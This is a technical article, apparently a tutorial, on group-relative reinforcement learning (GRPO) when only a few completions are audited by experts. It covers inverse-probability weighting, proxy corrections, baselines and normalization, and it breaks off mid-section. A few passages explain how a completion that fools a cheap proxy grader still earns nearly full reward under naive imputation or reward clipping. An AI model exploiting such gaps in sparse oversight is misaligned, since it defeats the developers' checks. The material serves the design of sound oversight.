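# Group-relative advantage normalization and loss aggregation when only a few completions are audited

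## How group-relative training works and what an audited reward is

Group-relative reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it answer the same prompt several times and comparing the answers with one another. Training makes an answer more probable if it earns more reward than the group's average, and less probable if it earns less. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to make a model better at mathematics. Several developers of openly released models now use GRPO or a close variant for reasoning, coding and agent tasks.

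GRPO is designed for groups in which every answer has a grade. In school mathematics, a program can grade each answer by comparing the final number with an answer key. Much valuable work has no key, and an expert may need an hour to decide whether a proof holds or whether code has a hidden flaw. A developer can perhaps pay for trusted checks on only one answer in a hundred. GRPO subtracts the group's average grade from each grade, divides by the standard deviation, and then averages over the tokens of the answers. These steps can change the size of a lone trusted grade, and in some cases erase it.

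### The policy gradient

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt $q$, it generates a completion $o$, one full answer, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The probability of the whole completion, $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The reward $R(q,o)$ is a number that grades the completion. Reinforcement learning looks for parameters that make the expected reward high, where the expectation runs over the completions that the model itself would produce:

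$$J(\theta) = \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, R(q,o).$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible completions, and the reward usually comes from a program or a person that offers no derivative. The policy gradient gets round both obstacles ("policy" is the field's word for a model seen as a chooser of actions). Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters, and calculus gives $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, so

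$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, R(q,o)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(q,o)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big].$$

The vector $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ is the *score* of the completion, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises its log-probability fastest. "Score" here does not mean a grade. We can therefore train the model by sampling some completions, multiplying each one's score by its reward, averaging the results and taking a small step in that direction. Each sample gives a noisy direction, but on average it is exactly the direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

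For example, suppose a model's only parameter is the log-odds of answering A, and it answers A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. The score is 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B, so the average of reward times score is 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.16. The expected reward equals the probability of A, and its derivative with respect to the parameter is also 0.16.

Practitioners rarely use the raw reward. They first subtract a baseline $b$, a reference level that does not depend on the completion whose score it multiplies. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write out the proof that this leaves the expected update unchanged. Its core is one line: the probabilities of all completions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so

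$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big] = b\, \nabla \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

With a baseline of 0.2, the toy model gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.2) × (−0.2), which is 0.16 again. But the variance of a one-sample estimate falls from about 0.102 to 0.058, because answer B now also provides information by showing that it did worse than usual.

A good baseline is close to the model's expected reward on the prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network trained to predict future reward. The critic is typically as large as the model, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. GRPO drops the critic and uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

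### The GRPO advantage and loss

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ completions $o_1, \dots, o_G$ and obtains a reward $R_i$ for each. It then computes an advantage, the number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a completion:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

The numerator is the centred reward. The denominator is the standard deviation of the rewards in that group alone. Every token of completion $i$ receives the same advantage, and the parameters then move so as to increase

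$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \frac{M_{i,t} - \beta D_{i,t}}{G\,|o_i|}\Big],$$

where $M_{i,t}$ is the smaller of two products:

$$M_{i,t} = \min\big[\rho_{i,t} \hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_i\big].$$

Training software minimises a loss, which is $J_{\text{GRPO}}$ with a minus sign in front. The expectation runs over prompts and over groups of completions. The length $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in completion $i$, and $t$ counts through them. The ratio

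$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

compares the probability that the model now gives to token $o_{i,t}$, after the prompt and the earlier tokens $o_{i,<t}$, with the probability it had under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of the model that generated the group. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the band from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest edge of the band. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a completion has a positive advantage, a token stops contributing once its probability has risen by more than 20%, which keeps one batch from dragging the model too far.

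The term $\beta D_{i,t}$ keeps the model close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually an earlier checkpoint, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty $D_{i,t}$. The penalty is $D_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \log x_{i,t} - 1$, where $x_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model. The penalty is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. Its average over the model's own samples is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

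Much of this machinery is idle at the first update after sampling. The model has not moved yet, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping does nothing. Apart from the penalty, the gradient is then

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{\hat A_i}{|o_i|}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q),$$

a weighted sum of scores. DeepSeek made only one update per round of sampling in the original experiments, so this plain form describes them well.

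For example, if two of the eight completions in a group are right and earn 1, and the other six are wrong and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the centred rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so the advantage is about 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The advantages sum to zero because the rewards are centred. A right answer of 200 tokens enters the gradient with a weight of 1.73 / (8 × 200) ≈ 0.0011 per token, and a wrong answer of 400 tokens with −0.58 / (8 × 400) ≈ −0.00018.

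The code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by $G$. Dividing by $G-1$ instead would give advantages of 1.62 and −0.54 for the same group. The code also sets a floor of $10^{-8}$ on the standard deviation, because eight equal rewards would otherwise mean dividing zero by zero. With the floor, all eight advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

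The group mean is not quite a legitimate baseline, since it contains the reward of the very completion it corrects. The flaw turns out to be harmless. Liu and colleagues show that

$$\frac{G}{G-1}\big(R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)\big) = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j,$$

and the right-hand side uses only the other completions as its baseline, which the proof above permits. In the group of eight, a right answer beats the average of the other seven by 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.857, and 8/7 × 0.75 gives the same figure. Centring thus shrinks the expected gradient to seven eighths of its proper length and leaves its direction alone, so a slightly larger learning rate makes up the difference. Large groups also come close to the precision of an ideal critic. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) contains a proof that the leading part of the variance, which falls in proportion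 to $1/G$, matches that of an estimator that knows the true expected reward in advance. The extra cost of estimating it from the group falls as $1/G^2$.

These results concern only centring. Developers disagree about the rest of the formula, so a reader can't tell from the name "GRPO" in a training report which divisor the developer used. DeepSeek's original recipe sampled 64 completions per question, set $\beta$ to 0.04, and divided by the group standard deviation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) keeps that division. Liu and colleagues removed it and the division by $|o_i|$, arguing that both bias the update, and called the result Dr. GRPO. *DAPO* (2025) keeps the standard deviation but averages over all the tokens in a group and uses only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses the centred reward alone as the advantage but still averages over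 each completion's tokens. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) builds on GRPO with later improvements. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained specialist models with GRPO at settings close to its earlier ones, then merged them by distillation, in which one model learns to match the output probabilities of several teachers.

### Random audits and inverse-probability weighting

In DeepSeek's first GRPO experiments, a reward model, which is a network trained to grade answers, supplied a reward for every completion. Where expert judgement is scarce, one option is to use it to build a better automatic grader. DeepSeek did this in DeepSeek-V4 for tasks that are hard to verify, using written rubrics and a model that learns to judge as well as to answer, and reports needing only a small set of human annotations. In random auditing, an expert instead checks a few randomly selected completions,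 and the result of each check is used directly as that completion's reward. This is an audited reward, and the probability that a given completion receives one is its audit probability, $p$.

The idea is older than GRPO. The Arbital article *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that consults a human about each action with a very small probability and otherwise does what it predicts the human would have told it to do. A companion article, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, turns this into a training procedure in which people label a random subset of the cases the system meets in use, and the system continues training on those labels. Random choice keeps the labelled cases representative of the rest, which they would not be if experts looked only at short or suspicious answers.

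An audited reward still stands for more than itself. At $p$ = 0.01, each check represents about a hundred completions, ninety-nine of which nobody examined. Inverse-probability weighting takes account of this by dividing the audited reward by its audit probability. Let $Y_i$ be the reward that the training program records for completion $i$, with 0 as the fill value, the number it enters when no audit took place. Then

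$$Y_i = \begin{cases} R_i/p & \text{with probability } p,\\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-p, \end{cases}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i \mid o_i] = p \cdot \frac{R_i}{p} + (1-p)\cdot 0 = R_i.$$

The average over audits equals the true reward for every completion and every value of $R_i$, provided that $p$ is above zero and the developer knows its value. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and use it to estimate totals from samples whose members had unequal chances of selection. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* applies the same reasoning to forbidden actions that an overseer detects only occasionally. The overseer makes the penalty inversely proportional to the probability of detection, so that the expected reward of a forbidden action stays below zero. The essay traces the principle to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted punishment to grow "in proportion as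 it falls short in point of certainty".

The recorded reward is correct on average but noisy. A true reward of 1 is recorded as 100 on the rare occasions when the expert audits the completion, and as 0 otherwise. The variance is $R_i^2(1-p)/p$, which is 99 in this case, so the typical error is about ten times the true reward. Training has to average over many audits before the signal can be distinguished from the noise. A developer alarmed by entries of 100 may want to shrink them. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does this automatically, which is why it deserves suspicion here.

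### Which operations keep the average right

The policy gradient does not need each reward separately. It needs a sum of rewards, each multiplied by a score and some constants. Hold the group of completions fixed, let only the audit draw vary, and write $c_i$ for everything that multiplies $Y_i$. As long as the $c_i$ do not depend on the outcome of the audits,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i c_i Y_i\Big] = \sum_i c_i\, \mathbb{E}[Y_i] = \sum_i c_i R_i.$$

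Audited training then has, on average, the same gradient as full grading. Multiplying by a score meets the condition, and so does dividing by the length of a completion or by a constant that the developer fixed beforehand. Subtracting the group mean of the recorded rewards also meets it, since that mean is a sum of those rewards with fixed coefficients. The fully graded gradient may still be a poor one. If dividing by length biases it, the audited gradient has the same bias on average.

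The argument can break down when the program divides a reward by a quantity that depends on the same reward. Consider a rule that replaces each recorded reward $Y$ with $Y/(1+Y)$. A completion worth 1 is recorded as 100 with probability 0.01 and as 0 otherwise, so the rule's average output is 0.01 × 100/101, or about 0.0099. Applying the rule to the true reward would give 0.5. A completion worth 2 is recorded as 200 with the same probability, and the average output is 0.01 × 200/201, or about 0.00995. Doubling the true reward therefore raises the average by only half a percent. Changing the learning rate cannot fix this, because the averages for the two completions are nearly equal.

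GRPO's divisor is open to the same objection, since an audited reward also enters the standard deviation of its group. How much harm this does depends on how many other rewards the group contains, and has to be calculated separately. The standard deviation causes a related difficulty in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which measures how far a reward model's weights would have to move before an advantage changed sign. This distance has an exact formula when the rewards are only centred. Dividing by the group standard deviation makes the advantage a nonlinear function of the change in weights, so the method has to use an approximation.

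Clipping and the optimizer are also non-linear parts of the training loop. After the first update on a batch, clipping removes the gradient of a token whose probability has risen too far only if its advantage is positive, and the sign of the advantage may depend on whether the completion was audited. The optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, usually rescales them by their recent size, and many programs also cap the length of any single gradient. An entry of 100 is the kind of input that triggers such a cap. Inverse-probability weighting therefore guarantees the average gradient only before clipping and rescaling, not the average change in the parameters. These effects follow from the algebra, but measuring how much they matter in practice requires training runs.

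### How audits fall across groups

Audits are spread over completions, while GRPO does its arithmetic on groups, so the useful question is how many audits land in the same group. If each completion faces an independent draw with probability $p$, the number of audits in a group of $G$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k \text{ audits}) = \binom{G}{k} p^k (1-p)^{G-k}.$$

With $p$ = 0.01 and groups of eight, a group has no audit with probability $0.99^8$, or 92.3%. It has exactly one with probability $8 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^7$, or 7.5%, and two or more with probability 0.27%. Among groups with at least one audit, about 96.5% have exactly one.

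A batch of 1,024 completions, for instance, makes 128 groups of eight and yields about ten audits. On average 118 of the groups have none and nine or ten have one, while a group with two or more turns up roughly once in three batches. Direct comparisons between two expert verdicts on the same prompt, the raw material of a group-relative method, are therefore very rare. Higher audit rates and larger groups make them more common:

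| Audit probability | Group size | No audit | Exactly one | Two or more | Exactly one, among groups with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 99.2% | 0.79% | 0.003% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 8 | 92.3% | 7.5% | 0.27% | 96.5% |
| 10% | 8 | 43.0% | 38.3% | 18.7% | 67.2% |
| 1% | 64 | 52.6% | 34.0% | 13.5% | 71.6% |

Even at DeepSeek's original group size of 64, a 1% audit rate leaves more than half of all groups with no audited completions, and most of the rest with only one. In groups of eight, an audited group usually has one completion with an expert verdict and seven without, and the training program must assign a number to each of those seven before it can compute a mean.

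## Recording missing rewards and subtracting the group mean

An unaudited completion has a true reward that nobody has observed. Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish this from a reward of zero. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) studied agents that incur a penalty each time they observe a reward. The agent's objective still includes the rewards it does not observe. The penalty slows learning. In their simplest problem, repeated choice among a few options with unknown average payoffs, the worst-case loss over $n$ rounds grows as $n^{2/3}$, compared with $n^{1/2}$ without the penalty.

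*Beyond Optimism* (2024) uses the Monitored Markov decision process, a framework in which the agent sees its rewards through a monitor that sometimes returns ⊥, for "unobservable", instead of a number. This differs from a sparse-reward problem, such as a long game in which a player can win points only at the end. The player receives many zeros but sees all of them, and each zero is the actual reward.

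GRPO cannot compute advantages from ⊥, so a developer has to either enter a number for each unaudited completion or leave that completion out of the calculation. This choice also determines whether the group mean is a useful baseline.

### Four ways to record a partly audited group

Let $Z_i$ equal 1 if the expert audits completion $i$ and 0 if not, and let $p_i$ be its audit probability. Let $h_i$ be its proxy reward, a cheap automatic score that every completion has. The developer can then record the group in any of these ways:

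| Method | Entry for an audited completion | Entry for an unaudited completion | Average over audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero fill | $R_i$ | 0 | $p_i R_i$ |
| Leaving out | $R_i$ | none | no entry to average unless audited |
| Zero fill with inverse-probability weighting | $R_i/p_i$ | 0 | $R_i$ |
| Proxy plus weighted correction | $h_i + (R_i - h_i)/p_i$ | $h_i$ | $R_i$ |

Plain zero fill, $Y_i = Z_i R_i$, gives an unaudited success the same entry as an audited failure. If every completion has the same audit probability $p$, the average entry is $pR_i$, so the reward gradient shrinks by a constant factor and a larger learning rate can compensate. The penalty for moving away from the reference model does not shrink, so the developer also has to scale $\beta$ down. If the probabilities differ, zero fill also biases training. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and an expert checks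 5% of short answers and 1% of long ones. A correct short answer then has an average entry of 0.05 and a correct long answer 0.01, so training favours short answers because experts read more of them. If the reward is instead −1 for a flaw and 0 otherwise, the averages for flawed answers are −0.05 and −0.01, so training favours flawed long answers over flawed short ones because experts read fewer of them.

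Leaving out is the closest match to ⊥. The program computes the group mean from the audited completions only and gives every other completion an advantage of zero. If $A$ is the set of audited completions in the group and $n$ is their number, then

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in A} R_j \quad \text{for } i \in A, \qquad \hat A_i = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

This works when an expert has checked several completions of the same prompt. When $n = 1$, however, the audited completion's reward is also the group mean, so its advantage is $R_i - R_i = 0$ whatever the expert decided. At a 1% audit rate in groups of eight, an audited completion is the only one in its group with probability $0.99^7$, or 93.2%. The developer would therefore get no training signal from 93% of the audits it pays for, and from 53% of them even in groups of 64.

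Inverse-probability weighting, $Y_i = Z_i R_i / p_i$, keeps every audit and corrects for unequal probabilities. In the example above, it divides by 0.05 for short answers and by 0.01 for long ones, so correct answers of both kinds average 1. It requires a known audit probability above zero for every completion. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a worst-case standard of optimality for problems where some rewards may never be observable. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which no reward is ever visible, as hopeless. An audit scheme has the same limit if, for example, no expert will ever read a proof longer than fifty pages, because no weight can recover the rewards of those proofs.

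People sometimes normalise the large weights, dividing them by their sum, to reduce variance. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*, discuss an estimator that divides by the probability of including a sample. Its variance was so high that they had normalised the weights in earlier work, which biased the estimates. If a developer computes a group mean this way from a single audited completion, the result is $(R_i/p_i)/(1/p_i) = R_i$, again the completion's own reward.

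Proxy plus correction starts from the cheap score and adjusts it when an audit shows the score to be wrong:

$$Y_i = h_i + \frac{Z_i}{p_i}(R_i - h_i), \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y_i \mid o_i] = h_i + (R_i - h_i) = R_i.$$

The average is right however bad the proxy is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, built a general statistical method on this idea. To estimate the average of some costly measurement, they take a model's average prediction over $N$ unlabelled cases and subtract its average error over $n$ labelled ones:

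$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big).$$

Here $f$ is the prediction rule, and in this formula $Y_i$ is the hard-to-obtain measurement itself. The estimate's variance is the variance of the errors divided by $n$, plus the variance of the predictions divided by $N$. Good predictions make the errors small, and $N$ is large because predictions are easy to produce. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians already knew this estimator as the difference estimator. The proxy must not depend on the audits that correct it. A developer may train a proxy on past audits, but if today's verdicts have already changed today's proxy scores, the correction is no longer exact on average.

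The correction for an audited completion must be divided by the audit probability $p$. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* extends a method for monitored problems that learns a model of the rewards and uses its estimates for learning. Angelopoulos and colleagues call treating predictions as measurements the imputation approach, and warn that its conclusions may be invalid. Consider a completion that fools the proxy, with $h_i = 1$ and $R_i = 0$. If the developer enters the proxy for unaudited completions and the unweighted expert verdict for audited ones, the average entry at $p$ = 0.01 is 0.99, so fooling the proxy still earns almost the full reward. With the weighted correction, the entry is 1 with probability 0.99 and 1 − 100 = −99 with probability 0.01, which averages to zero.

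### The group mean with a single audit

Both weighted methods record rewards that are correct on average, and the previous section showed that subtracting their mean keeps the average gradient correct. That result doesn't cover how the subtraction affects the noise. The results below are derived from the formulas, not from training runs.

Suppose the expert audits one completion, number $J$, chosen uniformly at random from the group. Each completion has an audit probability of $1/G$, so the program multiplies the audited reward by $G$ and records zero for the rest. The group mean is $GR_J/G = R_J$. Subtracting this mean gives the audited completion an advantage of $GR_J - R_J = (G-1)R_J$ and every other completion an advantage of $-R_J$.

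Write $s_i$ for the score of completion $i$ and $\bar s$ for the average score in the group. The update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\Big[(G-1)R_J s_J - R_J\sum_{i \neq J} s_i\Big] = \frac{1}{G}\Big[G R_J s_J - R_J \sum_{i=1}^{G} s_i\Big] = R_J\,(s_J - \bar s).$$

Averaging over the $G$ equally likely choices of $J$ gives

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} R_i(s_i - \bar s) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i - \bar R)\,s_i,$$

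where $\bar R$ is the group's mean true reward. The two sides are equal because $\sum_i R_i \bar s$ and $\sum_i \bar R s_i$ are both $G\bar R \bar s$. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, prove the general version: in such a sum it makes no difference whether one centres the rewards, the scores or both. The right-hand side is the centred update that the developer would get by auditing all $G$ completions. If the loss also divides by length, $s_i/|o_i|$ takes the place of $s_i$ and the algebra is the same.

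The two sides are equal only when summed over the whole group. A single audit gives just one term of the sum, $R_J(s_J - \bar s)$, in which the reward appears at full size, less a fixed fraction of itself.

If the model gets a prompt right 90% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0, the mean squared reward is 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 0² = 0.9. With a baseline of 0.9, a success counts 0.1 and a failure −0.9, so the mean square is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If the size of a completion's score is unrelated to its reward, the update from a lone audit therefore has about ten times the variance it would have with that baseline, and the developer needs about ten times as many audits to reach the same precision. Han and Hu's variance formula gives the same ratio. A baseline that differs from the mean reward by $m$ adds $m^2$ times the mean squared score to the variance, along with a term that vanishes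 under the same assumption. A baseline of zero differs by 0.9, which raises the factor multiplying the mean squared score from 0.09 to 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.9.

In a group of ten completions, nine right and one wrong, full auditing gives each right completion an advantage of 0.1 and the wrong one −0.9. With a single weighted audit, if the expert picks a right completion, the program records 10 for it and zero for the other nine, so the audited completion gets an advantage of 9 and each of the others gets −1. If the expert picks the wrong completion, the program records ten zeros, so every advantage is zero and the group produces no update, even though the expert found its only mistake.

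The averages are still correct. A right completion gets 9 in one draw out of ten, −1 in the eight draws that pick another right completion, and 0 in the draw that picks the wrong one, for an average of (9 − 8)/10 = 0.1. The wrong completion gets −1 in nine draws out of ten, for an average of −0.9. Training therefore still discourages the mistake, but only through audits of other completions.

If each completion is audited independently with probability $p$, the update for a group with exactly one audit has the same form, but is now $\frac{1}{Gp}R_J(s_J - \bar s)$. For example, with $p = 0.01$ and $G = 8$, if the audited completion is successful, its reward is recorded as 100 and the group mean is 12.5. The advantage is then 87.5 for the audited completion and −12.5 for each of the other seven.

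### The push on unaudited completions

Centred rewards add up to zero. If the audited completion has a large positive entry and the rest have zeros, centring makes the rest negative, and training lowers their probability although nobody has read them. If the audited reward is negative, training raises their probability instead. In the group of ten, auditing a right completion lowers the probability of the nine others, eight of which are also right.

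This spillover does no harm on average, for a simple reason. The model samples the completions of a prompt independently, so the audited reward $R_J$ carries no information about what another completion $i$ contains. The average score is zero, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[-R_J\, s_i] = -\mathbb{E}[R_J]\,\mathbb{E}[s_i] = 0 \qquad (i \neq J).$$

Over many groups, the pushes on unaudited completions point in no particular direction. In any one group, they still move the parameters. Splitting the update into two parts shows by how much:

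$$R_J(s_J - \bar s) = \frac{G-1}{G}R_J s_J - \frac{1}{G}R_J\sum_{i\neq J}s_i.$$

The first part on the right comes from the audited completion, and the second is the spillover. If all scores have the same typical size and that size is unrelated to reward, the spillover increases the variance by a fraction $1/(G-1)$, which is 14% in groups of eight and 1.6% in groups of 64. This is small next to the tenfold increase from the missing baseline, but it has no offsetting benefit, because subtracting the group mean removes no noise when there is zero fill and a lone audit.

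### Leave-one-out baselines

One might suspect that the problem lies in comparing a completion with a mean that includes its own reward. The leave-one-out baseline avoids this by comparing each completion with the average of the others. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, used it to train a network that plans short round trips through a set of cities. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient method described earlier. The network proposes several tours of the same map, and the lengths of the other tours serve as the baseline for each one. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought the method to language models under the name RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out):

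$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i}R_j\Big]s_i.$$

In one set of experiments on summarization and dialogue, RLOO consistently did better than PPO. A reward model graded every completion, so each baseline was an average of real grades.

With full grading, the leave-one-out baseline and the group mean are nearly the same thing: as the previous section showed, their advantages differ only by the factor $G/(G-1)$, which the learning rate can absorb. To show where the factor comes from, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, expand the group mean into its $G$ terms. The rewards of other completions are independent of completion $i$ and drop out on average. Its own reward remains, with weight $1/G$, and it cancels that share of the signal:

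$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i - \bar R)\,s_i\Big] = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{G}\Big)\nabla J = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla J.$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide to reinforcement learning for language models, predicts only modest gains from RLOO at reasonable group sizes. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, removes even that difference. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that standardised leave-one-out advantages are identical to GRPO's.

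The factor matters more when the number of graded completions varies. Liu, Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when training a model to write fast GPU code over several rounds of revision, because some attempts became invalid and left later rounds with fewer completions to compare. The problem is more severe for a developer who leaves unaudited completions out of the group mean, because the number of audits, $n$, replaces $G$ in the formula. The expected gradient is multiplied by 1/2 in a group with two audits, 2/3 with three and 7/8 with eight. No single learning rate corrects all of these, but the leave-one-out baseline does, by multiplying each group's advantages by $n/(n-1)$. The baseline is undefined for a group with one audit, where the average of the other audited rewards would be zero divided by zero.

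Zero fill with weighting always leaves values to average, but the result is no better. In the group of ten with one audited success, the leave-one-out baseline of the audited completion is the average of nine zeros. Its advantage is therefore 10 instead of 9, and each of the others has −10/9 instead of −1, so the proportions are unchanged. In a group with no other audits, the audited completion is compared only with the fill value, so a developer who enters zeros has chosen a baseline of zero.

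### Choosing a better fill value

A developer can therefore restore the baseline by entering a better number. Let every completion start from the same value $f$, and let the audited one receive a weighted correction:

$$Y_i = f + \frac{Z_i}{p_i}(R_i - f).$$

This is the proxy formula with a constant as the proxy. The update from a single audit becomes $(R_J - f)(s_J - \bar s)$, and its average over audits is still correct for any $f$. In the group of ten with $f = 0.9$, auditing a right completion gives it an advantage of 0.9 and each of the others −0.1. Auditing the wrong completion gives it −8.1 and each of the others 0.9, which is now the largest update. The squared advantages in the group sum to 8.1 on average over the ten possible audits, compared with 81 under zero fill.

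The value of $f$ can't come from the current audits. It could be a moving average of past rewards, which Ahmadian and colleagues describe as a simple baseline for single-sample training. They found leave-one-out averages much more effective, but those need several graded completions per prompt. A single average also ignores differences between prompts. If the model always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half, the average is 0.5 and the mean squared difference from the true reward is 0.25. A separate estimate for each prompt would reduce this to zero. The mean reward is also not always the best target. Han and Hu recall that the baseline with the lowest variance is $\mathbb{E}[R\lVert s\rVert^2]/\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2$, which gives more weight to completions with large scores. They caution that the plain mean may be far from optimal, because longer completions tend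 to have larger scores and length often correlates with reward.

A proxy that varies between completions can do better than any constant, provided it is accurate enough. The variance from the audit draw is $(R_i - h_i)^2(1-p)/p$ for each completion. For a prompt with 90% success and an audit probability of 1%, this works out as follows:

| Value before correction | Mean squared error | Average variance from the audit draw |
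|---|---|---|
| 0 for every completion | 0.90 | 89.1 |
| 0.9 for every completion | 0.09 | 8.9 |
| Pass/fail proxy that agrees with the expert 95% of the time | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| Pass/fail proxy that agrees with the expert 85% of the time | 0.15 | 14.9 |

Here, a proxy with 85% agreement is noisier than entering 0.9 everywhere. The developer can reduce the noise by giving the proxy less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies prediction-powered inference to the evaluation of automatic metrics, replaces $h_i$ with $\lambda h_i$. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and a suitable $\lambda$ guarantees a variance no higher than that of the human labels alone. For a proxy that passes every answer, the error in this example is 0.10. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.9 is equivalent to entering 0.9 everywhere and lowers the error to 0.09.

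The proxy also restores comparisons within the group. When the expert audits one completion chosen uniformly, the centred update splits into

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(h_i - \bar h)\,s_i + (R_J - h_J)(s_J - \bar s),$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's mean proxy reward. The sum is ordinary group-relative training on the proxy. The other term is the lone-audit update from before, with the proxy's error in place of the reward, and it still spills over onto unaudited completions. A developer can stop the spillover by computing the baseline from the proxies alone and leaving each completion out of its own baseline:

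$$\hat A_i = h_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}h_j + \frac{Z_i}{p_i}(R_i - h_i).$$

Averaged over audits, this advantage equals $R_i$ minus a baseline that does not involve completion $i$, so the expected gradient is exactly $\nabla J$. An audit now changes only the advantage of the completion the expert read. The leave-one-out mean matters here because using the ordinary mean $\bar h$ as the baseline would make the expected gradient $\nabla J$ minus $1/G$ times the gradient of the expected proxy reward. Changing the learning rate would not remove that extra term.

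Stopping the spillover has a drawback in programs that reuse old samples or generate text with separate software. These programs multiply scores by ratios of new to old probabilities, and usually truncate the largest ratios to reduce noise. The truncated scores no longer average zero, so, as Han and Hu show, the choice of baseline affects the expected gradient. Subtracting the group mean of all the recorded rewards removes this dependence when the program uses one ratio per completion. With a separate ratio for each token, a bias generally remains unless the program also subtracts the average score at each token. A developer with heavily truncated ratios and a proxy that scores completions too high may therefore prefer to keep full centring and accept the spillover.

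Altering large entries is riskier with a proxy. If a developer limits recorded rewards to between −10 and 10, a completion that fools the proxy is recorded as 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and as −10 instead of −99 in the other. Its average recorded reward is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, so training rewards it almost as much as if no expert had ever checked it.

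## Dividing by the group standard deviation when every completion is scored

Unlike subtracting the group mean, dividing by the group standard deviation can change the direction of the expected gradient, even when every completion has a true grade. Each prompt gets its own divisor, so the model learns more from some prompts than from others. Critics call this weighting a bias, while defenders call it a step size that adapts to the prompt. The weight is easiest to calculate when rewards are 0 or 1.

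### How much weight each prompt gets

Let $\mu$ be the model's success rate on a prompt, the probability that a single completion is right. If right completions earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the expected reward is also $\mu$, so the ordinary policy gradient is $\nabla\mu$. The standard deviation of such rewards is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. In a very large group the sample mean and standard deviation nearly equal these values, and the advantages become

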